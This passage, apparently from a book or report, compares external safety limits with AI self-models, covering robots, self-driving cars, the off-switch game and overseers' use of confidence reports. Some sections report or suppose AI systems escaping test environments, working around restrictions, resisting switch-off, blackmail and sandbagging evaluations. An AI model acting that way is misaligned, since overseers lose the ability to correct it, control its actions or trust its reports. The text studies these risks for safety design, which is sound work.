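A single setting for caution can't fix both the blackout and the freeway incidents. Cars that ask for help less often at dark traffic lights may also ask less often at a row of cones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the cars would need to get better at telling when they need help.

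It is also important for a car to decide early whether to join a freeway. Suppose that a safe freeway trip scores 1 and a serious failure scores −20. Before the slip road, the car can take ordinary streets instead, for a score of −0.2, so it should join the freeway only if its chance of a safe trip exceeds 94%. Once it is in fast traffic, stopping might score −10, which lowers the threshold to 48%. A car with an 85% chance should therefore stay off the freeway, but if already on it, should keep driving until it can leave safely.

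Stopping on a freeway is dangerous, but that does not excuse the attempt to pass the patrol cars. During a traffic break, the vehicles behind the officers are already slowing down, so a car can slow or stop with them at little risk. At the construction closure, if other lanes or an exit were open, the car had options other than making an emergency stop or driving into the work zone.

The news reports do not explain why the cars went on. The software may have failed to recognise the closure, or it may have recognised it and judged that the cars could drive through. A more cautious threshold might have kept the cars out in the second case, but it would have made no difference in the first, because the software had detected no reason to stop.

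## Self-models compared with outside limits, and the risks of self-knowledge

An external limit might keep a car off a closed road that its software has failed to recognise as closed, even when a more cautious threshold wouldn't, because the limit doesn't depend on the car's own judgement. If Waymo's staff had barred the whole fleet from the closed stretch, each car would have stayed out without having to recognise the cones. Engineers have used external limits to protect people from machines since long before machines had self-models, so self-models need to offer something that those limits don't.

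### Limits on force, speed and access

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new version with the 2011 one. The standard covers functions that monitor a robot's speed, check that a stopped robot stays still, and limit the robot's stopping time and distance. For robots that work near people, power and force limiting reduces the harm from a collision, and speed and separation monitoring slows the robot to prevent one. These functions may run inside the robot, but they count as external limits because the task-planning software can't override them.

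The standard also sets how reliable the functions must be. Robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 mm/s need only meet performance level b, while all others must meet the stricter level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to run a robot for about three million hours, or 340 years, without such a failure. They can instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of simple parts, but nobody can do that for a neural network's estimate of its own abilities.

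Some protection has to work when no software, and therefore no self-model, is running. The new version of the standard requires a robot arm to hold a safe position if the power fails. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the whole application. Even a weak, slow arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife. The standard does not cover consumer products or service robots that deal with the public, so it does not apply to a household humanoid.

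Software agents can have external limits too. A timer can end a job after an hour, a prepaid account can stop an agent from spending more than $50, and a read-only password can keep it from deleting anything. These limits reduce the damage a failure can do, and they work without a prediction of whether the agent will fail. Other limits depend on detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags a model's attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is separate from the agent, but it can miss an attempt, whereas a read-only password works the same way every time.

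### A simple controller that takes over

Cutting the power is not a safe way to stop many moving machines, because they may fall or crash. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed an alternative called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it can do the system's usual job less well or not at all.

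The monitor relies on a set of states from which the simple controller is certain to recover. Suppose engineers have proved that the simple controller can return a delivery robot to its path from up to 50 cm away. If the robot is 45 cm away and the learned controller's next command could take it to 55 cm, the monitor has to switch now, because recovery from 55 cm is not guaranteed. This works even if the learned controller has no estimate of its own competence.

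The size of this safe region is difficult to choose. If it is too large, the monitor switches too late, and if it is too small, the simple controller takes over when nothing is wrong. A single region for all conditions has to suit the worst of them. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore had engineers' software certify many regions in advance and assemble the right one for the current conditions while the robot drives. They tested the system in settings ranging from simulation to a physical robot, and it stayed safe when they introduced faults. The monitor's decision took only 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

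In principle, developers could retrain the learned controller as often as they liked without repeating the safety argument, which concerns only the monitor and the fallback. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying these systems makes the argument depend on the controller after all. This could happen, for example, if engineers tested the monitor only in situations that the old controller tended to get into, and a new controller then got into different ones.

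### When one fault affects both the agent and its self-model

The best argument for external limits is that a fault that makes an agent worse at its task may also make it worse at detecting its mistakes. Safety engineers call such a fault a common cause. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of its tasks, and its self-model would miss a mistake on 10% of them. If the two failures are independent, the agent makes an undetected serious mistake on 0.1% of tasks.

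Now suppose that half of the mistakes come from faults that also keep the self-model from detecting those mistakes. The self-model then misses all of that half and 10% of the rest, so 0.55% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. Improving the self-model until it missed only 1% of the other half would only lower the total to 0.505%. Developers would do better to remove the shared faults or add a check that doesn't have them.

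According to *GURU* (2026), nuclear engineers' main common-cause concern with digital controls is software faults that are present in every identical copy of a program. Adding more copies gives no protection, so the established defence is to use different designs. A language model that judges its own work has a similar weakness, because gaps in its knowledge can produce both a bug and the confidence that there is none. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a second copy of the same model was still badly overconfident about the first copy's code. Anosognosia, in which people can be unaware of their own paralysis, is an extreme case in humans.

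How serious this is depends on which parts the agent and its self-model share. A worn gear doesn't affect a robot's processor, so software can detect the wear if it has a working sensor. A stuck thermometer is worse, because everything that relies on it gets wrong readings. External limits can also fail from the same causes as the agent. For example, a human supervisor who sees only the agent's own reports is not an independent check.

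*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out which information a safety system can accept. Safety standards normally forbid a car's verified safety layer from using a neural network's output. The paper instead uses a graph of which functions in the car depend on which others. The safety layer, which exists to catch missed obstacles, can use the network's lane markings if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, because a fault that hides an obstacle will not then spread to the lane markings. It can't safely use the output of an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault there could mislead both the detector and the safety layer. Lane detection and obstacle detection might still rely on the same dirty camera, so engineers would have to include the sensors in the graph.

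### What a fixed limit can't foresee

Supporters of self-models can reply that a fixed limit contains a model of the machine too, but one that doesn't change when the machine does. The usual rule for speed and separation monitoring shows this. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the highest speed at which a robot arm may move towards a person:

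highest speed = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − h

Here d is the distance to the person and C is the smallest gap allowed. h is the person's speed towards the robot, T is the robot's reaction time, and a is how quickly the robot can brake. The researchers set C = 0.25 m, h = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s and a = 2.5 m/s². With a person one metre away, the robot may move at up to 0.56 m/s.

If the brakes wear until a is only 1.5 m/s², this limit is no longer safe. The robot and the person would together cover about 1.03 metres before the robot stopped, so the robot would hit someone a metre away. A robot that measured its own braking at each stop could put the new value into the same formula and slow to 0.38 m/s. A factory setting cannot adjust to all the wear, sensor drift and maintenance that Nguyen and colleagues expect in a humanoid. Unfamiliar tasks cause the same problem, since a speed that is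 safe with an empty gripper may be unsafe with a heavy load.

Fixed limits can be too strict as well. At half a metre, the formula requires the robot to be almost stationary, because it assumes the person is walking towards the robot. If the person is standing still, 0.8 m/s would be safe.

### Using both

The simplest combination lets a self-model tighten a fixed limit but never loosen it:

permitted speed = the lower of the fixed limit and the self-model's limit

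If the robot correctly detects worn brakes, it slows to 0.38 m/s. If it wrongly concludes that its brakes have improved, the fixed limit still holds it to 0.56 m/s. The worst a faulty self-model can do is slow the robot down unnecessarily, which is usually harmless in a factory but risky on a freeway. The rule also prevents any benefit from loosening a limit, such as the extra lifting force Musashi gained by estimating its motors' temperature. A designer who wants that benefit needs much stronger evidence that the self-model is right.

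The safety layer in Bansal and colleagues' car has, in effect, a very small self-model, a capability limit simple enough for engineers to prove correct. The layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional program. It is guaranteed to detect an object whose height is at least k × distance + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, it is certain to detect an object half a metre tall within 30 metres. For such objects, the safe top speed of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² is 54 km/h, because it can stop from that speed in 30 metres. For objects 30 cm tall, the guaranteed range is only 10 metres and the safe speed about 28 km/h.

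An earlier version of the system could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car. The new one first sends the limit back to the neural network:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The safety layer checks it, and the car carries it out if it passes.
3. If it fails, the safety layer tells the network which limit it broke and asks for another proposal.
4. If the second proposal fails too, the safety layer takes its own safe action.

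Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action is always safe if the check never passes an unsafe action, the car always has a safe action available, and the safety layer is working in conditions it was designed for. The third assumption is the hardest to guarantee because it fails in unfamiliar conditions, which is also where a fixed limit is weakest. A familiarity check like the one for the robot in the office building could help detect when this assumption no longer holds.

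In one of the few measured comparisons, Parma and colleagues ran a simulated robot arm for 15,000 seconds on a repeated pick-and-place job, using recordings of a person moving nearby. In one version, an external module applied the usual speed rule. In two others, the controller itself predicted how small the gap between robot and person would get if the robot began to brake, and chose only movements that kept this gap above the minimum.

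| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached | Average speed, as a share of the planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| External module | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Built-in prediction, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |
| Built-in prediction, kept close to the path | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The third version completed 19 times as many laps as the external module, but self-knowledge doesn't explain all of the difference. The external module used the robot's reaction time and braking too. The built-in versions also had the person's measured acceleration and could move the arm aside, and the experiment didn't test these advantages separately.

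It also gives little evidence about which version was safer, because the researchers don't report how often each one let the gap become too small. In a test with a real robot and a person, the built-in controller sometimes moved the arm towards the person when the predicted gap was already below the minimum, because the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough. The researchers suggest a larger minimum gap. The calculation also missed its deadline in about one of every 250,000 control cycles, or roughly once every eight minutes, and the robot then repeated its previous command. It would be sensible to add an independent stop to such a controller. The stop could trigger well before the robot was close enough to hurt someone, but only outside the range of normal work, so it would rarely interrupt anything.

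### Three reasons to defer

External limits and self-models both deal with what an agent can do safely. An agent may also need to defer because it doesn't know what people want, or because it lacks permission. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to tidy up a customer database:

| Reason to defer | The agent's open question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about ability | Will merging these two tables lose any records? | Tests and results from similar tasks |
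| Doubt about what people want | Does tidying up include deleting old accounts? | An answer from the person who asked |
| Lack of permission | Is the agent allowed to delete customer data? | Approval from someone entitled to give it |

A self-model helps an agent judge only whether it can do a task, not whether the task is wanted or permitted. An agent with an excellent record of merging tables may still delete accounts that the company wanted to keep. It may know that its user would like some data deleted, but have no right to delete it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A better forecast of success would not have prevented this kind of mistake, and might have encouraged it.

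### The off-switch game

The best-known formal argument that uncertainty makes machines safer concerns the second reason. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that is considering a plan. The plan is worth U to a person, who knows the value of U, while the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off:

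| Robot's choice | Value if the person would allow the plan | Value if the person would press the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the plan and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is what it gains by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options:

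incentive = average of (U if positive, otherwise 0) − the larger of (average U) and 0

Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will block the plan if it is bad. The incentive to wait is therefore 6 − 2 = 4. The robot benefits from the off switch because the person's choice gives it information about what the person wants.

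Even if the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, and it remains better than acting at once unless she is wrong more than 40% of the time. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth exactly 2, waiting gains nothing even when she always chooses correctly. If she ever makes a mistake, the robot does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of the plan's value has no reason to wait for the person's decision unless she is perfectly rational.

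They also derive the incentive for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive = σ² × S − |μ| × P

S measures how strongly the person's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and P is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the loss from her mistakes. When σ is zero, only the loss remains. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), likewise finds that when the person is not fully rational, only an uncertain robot will leave the switch alone.

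### What knowing one's limits adds to the game

Doubt about ability does not have the same effect. Suppose the robot knows exactly what the person wants but has only a 60% chance of managing it, and that success is worth 10 and failure −10. Acting is again worth 2 on average. If the person can't predict success any better than the robot can, she will approve the attempt, since 2 is more than 0. Waiting is then worth 2 as well, so the robot gains nothing from her oversight and has no reason to preserve the switch, even if it has a perfect model of its own limits.

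Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that even a robot with the right goal has a reason to defer to a person who might know something it doesn't, such as that one of its gears is about to break. But a better self-model would weaken this reason, because the person would have less to add. A robot that is sure of its goal would defer only when it expected the person to serve that goal better than it could, so it would bypass her if it expected her to stop a plan it was confident would work.

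Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain about what people want than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to wait for a person's decision but is less useful. They also note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. The game they analyze has only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the person's wishes in another way, it might disable the switch first and find out later. The result supports building agents that are uncertain about their goals, but it doesn't guarantee that such agents will accept being switched off.

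### Would a robot that protects itself resist being switched off?

Some designs, such as those with homeostatic rewards, reward a machine for staying in good condition. Suppose a robot earns one point for every hour that its body is undamaged. If it has 100 hours of service left, it would miss out on 100 points by being switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. This is true even if its designers only meant to stop it from burning out its motors.

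How the designer defines the reward matters. If the robot instead loses a point for every hour that a motor is too hot, it loses no points while switched off, because a motor that is off doesn't overheat. Treating the limit as a constraint goes further, since a constraint rules out some actions and gives no credit for staying within it. The controllers that Parma and colleagues built work this way. They follow the planned path as closely as they can while keeping the predicted gap large enough, so they never gain by extending their own working life.

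Nguyen and colleagues recommend the same approach for humanoids that update themselves. An update would have to leave the robot inside a permitted region, however much it improved performance. They find that existing systems don't explicitly prevent an update from removing an ability the robot needs for safety, which could include the ability to stop.

A badly chosen constraint can be worse than a reward, because no benefit to anyone else could outweigh breaking it. For example, if a robot must stay in working order, switching it off might break the constraint. A designer can check for this by asking whether a switched-off robot would satisfy the constraint. "Keep every motor below 80 °C" passes, but "keep the battery above 20%" may not, because a battery slowly drains in storage.

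Constraints can also be hard to impose on agents that learn. The four-legged robots trained to avoid overheating learned from penalties, and an agent can accept a penalty in exchange for a large enough reward. A true constraint would require a program outside the agent to enforce the limit.

Even a well-chosen constraint removes only the motive that the self-protection reward created, and the task can create another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Language models have no body to protect, but Anthropic describes tests in which a model acted against a user's instructions for reasons of its own, such as protecting another model. The company also reports substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in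 its earlier blackmail tests. Leaving self-protection out of an agent's reward is sensible, but it does not ensure that the agent will allow people to switch it off.

### When self-knowledge serves a harmful goal

A self-model helps an agent choose better what to attempt, whatever its goal. It can therefore help an agent with harmful goals of its own avoid detection, and it can also help an attacker who uses an agent. Barkan and colleagues conclude that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour. They warn that calibration could improve quickly and recommend that researchers keep testing for it.

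Accurate self-assessment could also help a model deliberately score low on a test, for example to make developers underestimate it. A model that knew which questions it could normally answer could aim for a believable score, whereas random answers would be easy to spot. The model's own account of its abilities would then be especially untrustworthy, and evaluators who relied on it could be misled.

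Self-knowledge can still be a good idea for some agents despite these risks, but its benefit depends on the agent's goals. A spending cap or a read-only password works even if the agent is dishonest. This is a reason to put external limits in place before improving an agent's self-assessment, and not to replace them with it.

Developers may also be able to keep the estimate outside the agent. Records of past runs and probes of internal activity can predict an agent's failures about as well as the agent can, and sometimes better. A monitor that uses them can stop a task without showing the agent the forecast. A capable agent could still work out its own chances, but developers wouldn't have to train it to do so.

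### When people rely on a confident report

Even an honest agent can cause harm through the way people respond to it. In the experiments by Conlon and colleagues, people tended to follow a robot's report of its confidence whether or not the report was accurate. An accurate report can also be a problem if people use it to decide what not to check.

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and fails at 10 of them. A supervisor who checks every job catches 80% of the failures, so she misses two. The agent then starts to report its confidence. It reports high confidence in 90 jobs, six of which fail, and low confidence in the other 10, four of which fail. These reports are informative, because a low-confidence job is six times as likely to fail. But if the supervisor now checks only the low-confidence jobs, she misses all six failures in the high-confidence group and, on average, 0.8 of the four in the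 group she checks. The number of missed failures rises from two to 6.8.

The reports would help if the supervisor had time for only 10 checks anyway. Checking 10 jobs at random would let about 9.2 failures through, compared with 6.8 if she checked the ones the agent doubts. Confidence reports are therefore useful for choosing what to check when time is limited, but dangerous when they lead people to skip checks they would otherwise have made.

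A supervisor can guard against this by checking some high-confidence jobs at random. If she checked 15 of the 90, she would catch a failure among them in a little over half of batches, and after several batches she would know roughly how often the agent is wrong when it is sure. She should keep checking every job in which one failure would be unacceptable, however confident the agent is.
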